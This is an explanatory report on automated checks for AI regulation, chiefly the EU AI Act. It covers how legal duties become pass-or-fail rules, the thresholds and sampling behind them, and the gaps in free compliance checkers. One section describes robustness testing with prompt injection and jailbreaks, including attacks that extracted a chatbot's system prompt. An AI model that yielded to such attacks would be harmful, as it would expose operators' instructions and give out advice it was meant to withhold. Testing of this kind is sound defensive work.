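# Automated compliance checks for AI regulation and whether they make AI safer

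## The rules, the tools that check them, and what safety would mean

An automated compliance check is software that compares an AI system, or the company that makes it, with a clause of a law or standard and returns a pass or a fail. Tool makers usually package many checks together, in what is called a check bundle here. A check bundle ties each test to a clause and stores each result as evidence that the company can show to a customer, an auditor or a regulator. Each pass-or-fail test is an acceptance criterion, and one bundle may hold dozens of them.

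The relevant clauses come from three texts. The EU AI Act is a law backed by fines. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard that companies can be certified against. The three differ in what they require and in what happens to a company that falls short, so passing a check means something different under each.

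### The EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The Act imposes few or no duties on most AI systems. High-risk systems fall between these two groups, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or rating a person's credit. Annex I lists existing product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI safety component in a product covered by one of these laws counts as high-risk if the law requires an assessment by an outside body.

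Articles 8 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, does most of the work of meeting them. Article 8 makes the others binding. Providers must manage risks (Article 9), use training and test data of adequate quality (10), write technical documentation before the system goes on sale (11), build in automatic logs (12), give users clear instructions (13), make human oversight possible (14) and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15).

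Article 9 has the closest connection to harm. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimates them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, adds what it learns from systems already in the field, and adopts measures in response. It must first change the design, then add safeguards for risks that design cannot remove, and then provide information and training for the organisations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Providers must also test the system before sale, against metrics and thresholds they set beforehand. The article contains no numbers, so the provider initially decides how much risk is acceptable and what score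 is good enough.

Article 15 is just as loose. It requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* page notes that the Act does not clearly define these terms. A standard like this, which nobody can apply without judgement, is called open-textured. The article is firmer in places. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a provider must declare the accuracy figures and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. A program can confirm that the declaration is there, but deciding whether the declared figure is high enough for a system that ranks job applicants takes judgement.

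Article 17 concerns the company more than the product. Providers of high-risk systems must keep a documented quality management system. The European Commission's *Article 17* page lists thirteen required elements, including a compliance strategy, test procedures with a stated frequency, data management, incident reporting, record-keeping and a statement of who is responsible for what. None prescribes a particular safety result. This is management-based regulation, in which lawmakers require firms to analyse their own risks, plan controls and keep records, but let the firms choose the controls.

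Providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have a separate set of duties. They must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A voluntary Code of Practice spells out these duties, and some of it can be made into checklists. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns a measure on who inside a company answers for risk into a detailed list for providers to work through.

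Only part of this applies today. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties a few days before most of them were due to take effect.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the nine bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions, including transparency rules |
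| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products under Annex I |

The lawmakers said they moved the date because standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification. On 2 August 2026, the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the parts of the Act that already apply, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

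A high-risk system put on the market before its compliance date is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A company that runs an Article 15 check in December 2026 is therefore preparing for a duty that does not yet apply to it, and nobody can yet have observed how the high-risk duties affect harm.

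### Harmonised standards

European lawmakers expected harmonised standards to give technical content to words such as "appropriate". The Commission requests a standard, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft it, and the Commission reviews the result. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Anyone who then follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity with the part of the law it covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, this in practice moves the burden of proof to the public authorities, who have to show that the product does not conform.

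The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure, done by the provider or an outside body, that shows a high-risk system meets the Act). Each cited standard has an annex containing a crosswalk, a table that matches articles of the Act to the standard's clauses. The crosswalk is an obvious starting point for writing automated checks.

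One standard, EN 18286:2026, has completed the whole process. It sets out a quality management system for AI providers, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, records that the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission's citation in the Official Journal made it applicable on 14 October.

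EN 18286 covers only Article 17, which concerns the company's procedures. A provider that follows it has good grounds to say that its quality management is in order, but still needs some other way to show that a given system is accurate or robust enough. The law is also unclear about whether the presumption extends to Article 17. Article 40 grants it for "the requirements set out in Section 2", as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* reproduces the text, but Article 17 is in Section 3. A paragraph that the European Union added to Article 40 in 2026 mentions a presumption for both sections, so lawmakers evidently assumed that it covers both.

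In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission for more openness about how the organisations that draft EU standards for AI work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters for automated checks because a check that copies a harmonised standard includes the drafters' decisions.

### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

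NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published version 1.0 of its framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions. *Govern* covers policies, roles and culture. *Map* covers establishing what a system is for, who uses it and whom it could hurt. *Measure* covers testing and monitoring, and *Manage* covers the resulting decisions about which risks to treat, which to accept and when to withdraw a system. The functions are divided into 72 subcategories, each a short description of a desired outcome. The subcategories set no thresholds, and NIST issues no certificate, so when a bundle returns "NIST: pass", the tool maker has chosen the pass mark.

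The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management system standard for AI, in the same family as ISO 9001 for quality. A company that adopts it writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and impacts, audits itself, and has its leadership review the results periodically. The company also chooses the controls that fit its risks from a list of 38 in an annex, and records why it left out the others. An outside certification body then audits the management system and, if satisfied, certifies it. The certificate does not cover any individual model.

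The European Commission does not accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a shortcut to complying with the AI Act. In its FAQ, the Commission says it ordered a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the quality management system in the Act. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, dates the first signal of this to May 2024. BSI (2026), the British standards body, found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 for several elements of Article 17 of the Act, including reporting serious incidents and communicating with authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 does offer controls for data management, but a company may choose to leave them out. A bundle that uses a crosswalk to count a pass under ISO/IEC 42001 as a pass under the Act can therefore report coverage that the law does not recognise.

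### The tools

The products on sale overlap, and many combine several functions. What separates them is the thing they observe.

Questionnaires record what staff say about a system. An employee answers questions such as "Does a person review rejections?", and the software converts the answers into a score or a list of gaps. EU law requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights, and the European Union has instructed the Commission's AI Office to develop a questionnaire template for them, "including through an automated tool".

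Document and evidence collectors connect to a company's code repositories, ticket systems and file stores. They fetch test reports, logs and approvals and file each one beside the clause it supports. With a crosswalk, one report can serve for all three texts, which is a large part of the commercial appeal. A collector can check that a risk assessment exists, is signed and is less than a year old, but it is much less able to check whether the assessment is any good.

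Release-pipeline rules run just before a new version of the software reaches users. Engineers write a requirement in a programming language, an approach called policy as code, and the pipeline blocks the release if the requirement isn't met, for instance because a bias test is missing or an accuracy score has dropped. The appliedAI Institute pairs parts of Article 15 with engineering practices suited to this kind of automation, including bias mitigation and containers, which give software the same isolated environment wherever it runs. Blocking the release gives a rule force, but its quality still depends on the test behind it and on who may override it.

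Model test suites run the AI system itself on prompts or labelled examples, score the outputs and compare the score with a threshold. They are the only tools here that measure the system's behaviour directly, though they do so under test conditions and on preselected inputs.

### Compliance, assurance and safety

Sales material for these tools tends to conflate compliance, assurance and safety. Compliance means that a company or system meets a rule. Assurance means that somebody else has good evidence for a claim about the company or system. Safety here means fewer or less severe harms to people than there would have been without the checks.

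The provider of a tool that ranks job applicants complies with one line of Article 15 by stating the tool's accuracy in the instructions. It provides assurance if it gives an employer enough evidence to trust that figure. Safety improves only if fewer applicants are wrongly rejected than would have been otherwise. Wrongful rejection counts as a harm here because the Act covers fundamental rights as well as health and physical safety.

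Showing that a check improves safety is hard because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the check. A check adds nothing if it catches a fault that engineers would have caught the next day, though the catch is recorded as a success. A firm may also buy a bundle because it was already careful, in which case its good record is weak evidence that the bundle helped. Even complete compliance leaves some harm in place, because Article 9 allows an acceptable level of remaining risk and covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information.

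A company is box-ticking when it produces the evidence a check requires without reducing the underlying risk or learning anything about it. This can happen in good faith, as when a conscientious compliance officer files an excellent report that no engineer reads.

### Six conditions

Passing a compliance check means more safety only if six conditions all hold. The list is this report's own and isn't part of any law or standard.

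1. The checks say what the rules say. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a guide from a German research institute, separates yes-or-no items, such as whether robustness test reports exist, from those that need judgement, such as whether the testing covered all relevant scenarios. A bundle that keeps only the yes-or-no items has dropped part of the duty.
2. A pass reflects the system's real risk. This is a question of validity, the degree to which a measurement reflects the thing people take it to measure. A system can score well on a bias test and treat actual applicants badly, if the test data look nothing like them.
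3. The duties reduce harm when firms carry them out. Lawmakers may simply have picked duties that do little good, and then a perfect check of perfect compliance would still help nobody.
4. The firm acts on the results. Somebody has to fix the fault, delay the launch or withdraw the product.
5. The evidence is honest, and someone independent confirms it. The company that benefits from a pass often writes the test, runs it and stores the result.
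6. All of this survives pressure to pass. Once contracts or market access depend on the result, staff have a reason for gaming, which means improving the result of a check without improving what the check stands for.

All six conditions must hold, and that can be less likely than any one of them holding. If each held in nine cases out of ten, independently of the others, all six would hold in only about 53 cases out of 100. This figure illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate for actual firms. In real cases the conditions are not independent. For example, an outside auditor supports the fifth condition and also makes gaming harder.

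Checks can do good even when a pass means little. A team may notice a hazard while answering a questionnaire, and a failed test may keep a bad product off the market. But these benefits come from doing the check or failing it, so a customer or regulator who sees only the certificate cannot tell whether either occurred.

Few studies measure how AI checks affect harm, so the evidence for the six conditions is uneven. Researchers can study the first two on AI directly, by comparing a check with the legal text or a test score with behaviour in use. Food safety, environmental law and finance have a much longer record on whether such duties reduce harm, because inspectors and statisticians in those fields have counted illnesses, spills and losses for decades. Their findings apply to AI only as far as the firms, hazards and inspectors are similar.

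## How a legal duty becomes a pass-or-fail check

A program can apply a rule only if it can look up or calculate every term in it, and the high-risk articles of the AI Act contain few such terms. Software developers have had this problem with other laws. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) cites a survey by Kosenkov and colleagues of research on making software comply with regulation. Of the 255 studies that reported a difficulty, 96 cited the abstractness of the rules. Someone has to replace the abstract words with something a program can compare, and the check applies that person's decisions every time it runs.

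### A rule that software can apply

Companies use the program Open Policy Agent to decide, for example, who may access a system and at what times of day. Other software sends it structured data, and it compares the data with written rules and returns a decision. The other software has to enforce that decision. If the decision is "no", a release pipeline has to stop the release itself, and an engineer can configure it to continue anyway.

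The simplest rules check only what someone has declared. *GOPAL*, Principled Evolution's open library of 94 rules for Open Policy Agent, includes a full example for contributors that covers general-purpose AI models. The check fails unless the submitted data says that both the technical documentation and a summary of the training data have been published. The rule doesn't examine either document, so its result is only as reliable as the submitted data. It also requires more than the EU AI Act, under which providers of these models must publish the summary but only keep the documentation. Principled Evolution calls its rules "executable interpretations" and invites readers to report misreadings.

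Other rules use measurements. AICertify, a companion tool still in beta, takes recorded conversations with an AI system, calculates metrics such as fairness scores, and passes them to GOPAL's rules, 29 of which concern the AI Act. The output is a dated report for an auditor. The maker also publishes tables that match each law's obligations to its rules. According to Open Policy Agent's *Principled Evolution (GOPAL & AICertify)*, the rules now implement every obligation in those tables. But the maker decided which obligations to list, so the tables may not cover the whole Act. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) investigates how much of the Act such tools cover.

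### One bundle in full

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) presents a bundle of 43 acceptance criteria for generative AI, grouped into six modules and written as rules for Open Policy Agent. Some run before release, some at release and some while people are using the system.

| Module | Criteria | Articles | When it runs | What it checks, for example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Lineage | 7 | 10, 11, 53 | Before release | Where the training data came from |
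| Risk Registry | 8 | 9 | Before release | Whether documents or prompts have changed since the last assessment |
| Robustness Testing | 9 | 15 | At release | What share of attacks the system withstands |
| Output Monitoring | 5 | 10, 13 | At release | Whether answers vary with the user's apparent age, income, origin or gender |
| Oversight Hooks | 7 | 14 | In use | Whether people review enough of the output |
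| Audit Logging | 7 | 12 | In use | Whether logs are complete and protected against tampering |

Paul and Nandy argue that the drafters of Articles 8 to 15 had predictive AI in mind, such as a model that scores loan applications. A generative system can give different answers to the same question. If it looks up documents before answering, its behaviour also changes when the documents do.

Many companies build on a model that another company trained, and they cannot document training data they never saw. For the underlying model, the bundle therefore checks only that the original provider's summary of the training data exists in a form software can read. It requires much more for data the company controls, including the source of each example used to adapt the model. Paul and Nandy tried the bundle on two systems. One of them, a chatbot that gives advice in a regulated field, passed the first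 check and failed the second. The company had adapted the model with 42,000 question-and-answer pairs, and a third of them came from a contractor with no documented quality process.

### From "appropriate" to a number

The robustness rule shows the whole path from legal text to stored result. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of robustness. Paul and Nandy turn this into a criterion that the system must withstand at least a declared share of attacks. To measure the share, the pipeline runs a set of hostile inputs. They include instructions hidden in text that the system reads (prompt injection), prompts that try to talk it out of its restrictions (jailbreaks) and attempts at deception suited to the system's field. The threshold comes from a formula:

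threshold = max(floor, claimed baseline − tolerated drop)

The claimed baseline is the robustness the provider states in its technical documentation. The tolerated drop is how far below that claim the provider will let the system fall. The floor is a minimum for the field. Paul and Nandy would take it from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. Until then, somebody has to choose the floor as well.

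The next table shows how the formula behaves for a made-up floor of 0.80 and a made-up tolerated drop of 0.05. The last column applies each threshold to the same system, which withstands 88% of attacks.

| Claimed baseline | Claim minus drop | Threshold | System that scores 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Fails |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | Passes |
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Passes |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Passes |

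A provider that claims 0.95 has to reach 0.90, while one that claims 0.85 has to reach only 0.80. A lower claim therefore lowers the threshold, though never below the floor. Low claims may put off customers, which gives providers some reason to aim higher. Still, the provider supplies at least two of the three numbers that set its own threshold. In a similar situation in finance, some banks have deliberately under-reported the risk estimates that determine how much capital they must hold.

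The design still has advantages. It catches a system that has become worse than its maker's description of it. Paul and Nandy also store all three inputs with their sources, so an assessor can dispute any of them. A human auditor who calls a system's robustness "adequate" also applies a threshold, but may never write it down.

The software also compares the threshold with the floor. A threshold from the formula can never be below the floor, because the formula takes the larger of the floor and another number. This second check therefore catches only thresholds set another way.

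Neither comparison allows for chance. In the chatbot case, the pipeline ran 200 attacks. If each attack is an independent trial, a system that withstands 88% of attacks in the long run would still reach 0.90 in about one run in five. Paul and Nandy do not make this calculation, but it means a team could turn a narrow fail into a pass by rerunning the test.

The chatbot failed its robustness check. In 23% of attempts, attacks extracted the system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions), and in 8% they obtained advice the chatbot was supposed to refuse. Paul and Nandy report that both results missed the threshold. The chatbot withstood 77% and 92% of the attacks, respectively, so the second result is a failure only if the threshold was above 92%. The case study does not state the threshold, even though the method's main promise is that every threshold is declared.

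### The stored record

Finally, the software writes a record that names the article and sub-paragraph, the result and the inputs behind it. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a specification from one of Europe's official standards bodies, gives a complete example for a fictional assistant that summarises customer support tickets and drafts replies, and that might leak personal data.

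| Step | ETSI's example |
|---|---|
| Legal source | Article 15 of the AI Act and Article 25 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR |
| Requirement | No readable personal data in answers or logs |
| Measurement | Share of outputs and log entries in which a scanner finds personal data |
| Threshold | At most 0.5% |
| Schedule | Every week and at every release |
| Result | 0.3%, a pass |
| Evidence | The scan results, kept for 180 days |

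The requirement allows no personal data at all, while the threshold allows it in fewer than one output in 200. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is impractical because scanners raise false alarms, and that the engineering team documented a rate below 0.5% as an acceptable risk. At the measured rate, the scanner would flag 30 outputs in every 10,000, and the system's official status would still be "conformant". The status alone doesn't show this rate, but someone who reads the full record can see it and ask who decided that it was acceptable.

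Auditors will find such records hard to compare as long as each tool has its own format. Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) propose a common format in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*. They would extend OSCAL, a NIST format for cybersecurity evidence, with 16 properties for AI, including a place to record why someone accepted a risk. Their software writes the evidence as a by-product of training the model.

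### How much sampling is enough

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. Paul and Nandy sort the system's actions into three modes. A person must approve irreversible actions before the system takes them. The system carries out reversible actions of moderate importance at once, and a person reviews them within a set time. The system takes all other actions freely, and people review a sample of them.

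Staff reviewed 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily responses, or 0.4%. Paul and Nandy write that the sample had to be large enough "to detect a 5% quality deviation at 95% confidence", and that the criterion flagged 0.4% as "far short". They don't give the formula or the number of reviews it required. Their wording fits more than one formula, and the calculations that follow are not theirs.

Suppose the rule means that if 5% of responses are faulty, reviewers should have at least a 95% chance of seeing a faulty one. The chance that *n* randomly chosen responses contain no fault is 0.95 to the power *n*, which first falls below 0.05 when *n* is 59. The company's sample of 50 gives a 92% chance of seeing a fault, so on this reading it was nine reviews short.

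Now suppose the rule means that reviewers should be able to estimate the share of faulty responses to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of responses to review is *n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.05², where *p* is the true share. It gives 384 in the worst case, when *p* is one half, or about 372 after correcting for the total of only 12,000 responses. On this reading the company did less than a seventh of the required reviewing. If the company may assume that *p* is close to 5%, the same formula gives only 73.

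"Far short" describes 50 responses well when the comparison is 372 but poorly when it is 59, so the verdict depends on which reading the programmer coded. It also depends on the time window, because a company that reviews 50 responses a day has seen 100 after two days, and by then its chance of having met at least one fault is above 99%. Article 14 contains no number that would settle which reading or time window to use.

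Expressing the sample as 0.4% is also misleading, because the number of reviews matters far more than the share of responses reviewed. A sample of 59 would work almost as well if the chatbot gave 1.2 million responses a day. If reviewers miss one fault in five, the sample has to grow to 74. Staff read these responses after customers have received them, so a review can protect only later customers.

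Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for possible biases, but a chatbot produces free text, which has no simple outcome to compare between groups. Paul and Nandy therefore measure eight features of the answers, including how firmly they recommend something, how they frame risk and how often they include a disclaimer or a refusal. The software sends the same request many times, changing only a hint about the user's age, income, origin or gender. A statistical test then shows whether any feature varies between groups by more than chance would explain, and the system passes if none does. A small sample therefore helps the provider, because it makes real differences harder to detect. With 500 requests, the chatbot failed on three of the eight features.

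Fewer requests would have made a pass more likely. Imagine a chatbot that refuses 30% of requests from one group and 20% from another. With 500 requests per group, chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in 10,000, and the system would fail. With 50 requests per group, chance would produce it about one time in four, and the same system would pass. The rule needs a fixed minimum number of requests to prevent this.

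### What the evaluation measured

Paul and Nandy compared their bundle with a manual audit of the same systems by lawyers and engineers. The bundle reproduced all eight of the audit's findings on the chatbot and all four on a second system, which writes 3,500 marketing texts a day.

A document review could easily miss some of these findings. The chatbot's log did not record a setting that controls how much its answers vary, so two customers could have received contradictory advice with no record to explain why. The marketing system's safety filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful texts but let through 34% of misleading claims that were technically true. A bundle that tested only for openly harmful texts would have given this filter an excellent score.

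The audit of the chatbot took 72 hours by hand and 18 hours with the bundle. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures that the software had flagged, so most of the saving came from faster evidence collection. This is useful because it gives experts more time to judge the files instead of gathering them. Paul and Nandy give no figure for the work needed to write the rules and adapt them to each company.

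The results support the limited claim that software can match an audit more cheaply. They do not directly measure harm. If the auditors overlooked a fault that hurts customers, the bundle could overlook it too and still score eight out of eight. The paper tests only two systems and does not describe any step to finalize the criteria before the auditors reported. It reports the bundle's coverage of Articles 8 to 15 as 43 out of 43, but 43 is only the number of criteria in the bundle. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that a "failure" means a gap relative to their own reading of the law, and they name misplaced confidence in a pass as the main risk.

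The bundle also leaves out duties that fall on the organisation, including quality management (Article 17), the conformity assessment procedure (Article 43) and registration (Article 49). It assumes that somebody has already decided whether the system is high-risk. The bundle and EN 18286 therefore cover different parts of the Act.

Paul and Nandy counted three violations that could bring a fine, but they expected the high-risk duties to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed the duties behind two of these violations, under Articles 9 and 14, until December 2027 for this chatbot.

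### What continuous checking catches

The study's strongest evidence for automation comes from changes to the chatbot's search index that nobody assessed. The chatbot searches this index of 84,000 documents before it answers, and the company rebuilt it three times in six weeks. Over that period, the rate of hallucinations (made-up answers) on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. If those questions were typical of the 12,000 that customers ask each day, the chatbot was giving about 470 more wrong answers a day.

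The existing safeguards were unlikely to catch the problem. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification", and a rebuilt index does not clearly count as one because the model stays the same. The company audited the chatbot by hand every quarter, but a six-week problem could easily fall between two audits, and yearly audits would leave a much longer gap.

One of the bundle's rules caught the first rebuild by comparing a digital fingerprint of the index with the fingerprint from the last assessment. Any edit changes the fingerprint, so the rule detects that something has changed but not how serious the change is. The rule is useful because it triggers further checks. The lowest grade of alarm starts a new round of robustness tests within four hours. The middle grade adds a review by a person within 48 hours, and a new capability in the model leads to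 a full reassessment. The study does not report what the company did about the errors afterwards.

The full set of checks before release adds about 45 minutes, 32 of them for the robustness tests. A company can run these checks on every new version, but it could not do a 72-hour audit each time. This is the best argument for automated checks, because an AI system can get worse between audits without anyone intending it.

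Under ETSI's assessment method, a company translates each requirement into a metric, sets a threshold and a schedule, and has to justify the threshold by the system's intended use. Software then takes the measurements, compares them with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. A new model triggers an assessment, and so can a warning sign such as a sudden change in the incoming data. The method also requires companies to identify known sources of uncertainty in their measurements, unlike Paul and Nandy's comparison of a score with a threshold. As ETSI notes, the AI Act does not mandate the method.

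In a second fictional example from the specification, a system fails its check. A model forecasts sales for an online shop, and a daily check measures how far incoming data have drifted from the training data. The engineers set the limit at 0.20, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a major shift. When the index reaches 0.27, the status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)" and the report sets an eight-day deadline for retraining the model. Here the check works as its supporters hope, finding a problem early and setting a date for fixing it. The company being audited still leads the choice of metrics and thresholds. If it opts for self-assessment, it also reviews the results and declares its own conformity.

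Continuous measurement suits only some of the Act's duties. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the high-risk duties down into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 verification activities. It labels each activity as either a control (a procedure, document or safeguard) or a test of how the system behaves. A count of its tables gives 53 controls and 13 tests. For most of the activities, software can therefore confirm that a control exists more easily than that it works.

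Some of the tests only check whether the company did its own testing. For attacks, Buscemi and colleagues have the assessor examine whether the company conducts adversarial testing, but they set no score to reach. They tried the mapping on a system at Scania, a Swedish vehicle manufacturer, that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. The entry for attacks records that engineers tested the system with synthetic attacks, again without a pass mark. A system that withstands 88% of attacks when its maker claimed 95% could therefore pass one check of Article 15 because the maker ran the tests, and fail another because the score is below the claim.

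## What is lost between the legal text and the check

Article 15 does not specify how robust a system must be, so two checks of it can give opposite results for the same system. This makes it hard for even a careful programmer to meet the first condition, that a check matches the rule behind it.

### Words without a fixed boundary

People can agree on the clear cases under an open-textured standard without being able to say in advance where the boundary lies. Legislators often choose such wording deliberately. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) explains that it stays usable when technology changes and lets courts apply the law to facts its drafters never saw. An "appropriate" level of robustness can be higher for a medical device than for a tool that sorts CVs, and it can rise over the years because Article 8 ties the requirements to the state of the art.

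A program needs a single, definite boundary before it can run. Code is always more specific and less flexible than the law it implements, according to *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022), so the engineers who write it gain the power to build in their own interpretation. An engineer who sets a robustness threshold at 0.85 has answered the legal question of what level a regulator or court would accept, but may well regard the number as a technical setting.

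People who coded laws long treated the work as literal translation. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) reports that newer research questions this approach. The person who decides how to code a rule may not read the law. *Catala* (2021), a paper on a programming language for legal texts, reports that in French public agencies, lawyers write a detailed specification of a statute and programmers turn it into code, often without going back to the statute.

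Turning a legal duty into code can change what is checked, as well as the numbers used. Article 10 requires providers to look for "possible biases" in their data, but Paul and Nandy's bias test measures a chatbot's answers, which is arguably closer to what users experience. Their bundle's checks on the data mainly cover where the data came from.

The test varies some user traits, but not religion or language. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft European quality management standard, describes fundamental rights as applying regardless of both. A chatbot could therefore pass the test even if it gave worse advice to users who mentioned their mosque.

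The test can also fail a fair system, because some differences between groups are justified. A good financial adviser, for example, would recommend more caution to a pensioner than to a 25-year-old. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their eight features simplify the idea of bias and will miss some biases.

### What the free checkers cover

Many companies first meet the Act through a free online checker, one of which had about 344,000 visits in May 2026. For *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues searched Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and the store for customised versions of ChatGPT. In September 2025 they inspected the 45 tools they had found. They kept the 12 that were open to the public, assessed a system, had a following and used the final text of the Act. Companies made six of the 12, and the European Commission made one.

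Eight of the 12 tools are questionnaires, two are chat assistants, and two analyse technical material, such as a model's documentation or benchmark results. Tao and colleagues looked for 18 articles of the Act in each tool's questions and results.

| Subject (article) | Tools that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Banned practices (5), high-risk classification (6) | 10 each |
| Transparency towards users (50), classification of general-purpose models (51) | 9 each |
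| Risk management (9), data (10), technical documentation (11), instructions (13), human oversight (14) | 5 each |
| Logging (12), accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15) | 4 each |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (27), registration (49) | 3 each |

The tools mostly work out which category a system belongs to. Their coverage is about half as high for the Act's obligations on providers of high-risk systems. None of the eight questionnaires covers Article 15, and seven, including the Commission's, cover none of Articles 9 to 15. One question can establish that a system sorts job applicants, but judging its training data requires evidence about the data. Some makers promise only a classification, so a tool that stops there does what its maker promised.

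The four tools that cover Article 15 have other weaknesses. The two technical tools, one of which is COMPL-AI, do not classify the system. The chat assistants cover both classification and Article 15, but what they cover may depend on how the user phrases the question. Tao and colleagues gave one assistant the same prompt with two underlying models. It wrongly classified the system as prohibited with GPT-4o and correctly classified it as high-risk with GPT-5. In another conversation, an assistant corrected the same kind of mistake only after the user objected. An objection might also lead it to change a correct answer.

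Questionnaires can also misclassify AI systems. The Act's ban on real-time remote biometric identification applies to law enforcement in public places. The TÜV Risk Navigator offered the option "real-time biometric identification" without those limits, and anyone who chose it got the result "prohibited". To continue, a private company with such a system had to answer, inaccurately, that it used none of the listed practices. A competing tool included the limits in its question. Tao and colleagues saw no tool that checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent.

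They also filled in each of the eight questionnaires for six AI systems, which produced 48 reports. The systems were emotion recognition at work, a CV-screening tool, a shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model, a spam filter and a model used only for research. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedging word such as "may" or "if". The figure was 34% for the TÜV tool, 83% for the Commission's and 92% for Statworx's AI Act Quick Check, whose reports averaged 46 words.

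Counting words is a crude measure, and an honest report on a law with terms open to interpretation needs some hedging. Tao and colleagues object that the reports often don't separate doubt about the law from doubt about the facts. A better report would name the missing fact and explain how the answer depends on it.

The reports also gave few practical steps. Of their 220 sentences with words such as "must", "should" or "need", 168 gave no instruction, mostly because they only named a duty. Four of the eight tools did not establish in their reports whether the user was a provider or a deployer, although the two have different duties.

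Tao and colleagues warn that reliance on these tools may foster "a false sense of compliance". A developer without legal training could take a plausible report as evidence of readiness and never build a missing safeguard, which could harm customers. This is an inference from the gaps in the tools, since the study did not observe what users did afterwards. The study also left out the paid governance platforms that some of the same makers sell, and the tools may have improved since September 2025. Even so, a favourable result from most of the free checkers gives no information about compliance with Articles 9 to 15.

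### When people turn law into software

A hedged report leaves the user to interpret a vague legal word, while a check bundle replaces the word with a number. In *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024), programmers did both in an experiment on US bankruptcy law, which poses the same translation problem as AI regulation.

The 25 participants formed 15 teams. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had up to five hours to turn a short legal excerpt into a web questionnaire. The excerpt lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts from fraud, child support, alimony, and student loans unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship".

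Part of the task required no legal judgement. The tools had to treat each kind of debt separately, so a person who owes both child support and a student loan should get advice on both. Only two of the 15 tools did this correctly, one from each type of team. Several teams of computer scientists thought that a fraudster could escape a debt by enrolling as a student, and built that rule into their tools.

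The law students generally described the law correctly, but their outlines and flowcharts often did not specify what should happen to someone with several debts, so the programmers guessed. The mixed teams had one success in six and the others had one in nine, which is too few cases to show whether a lawyer helps.

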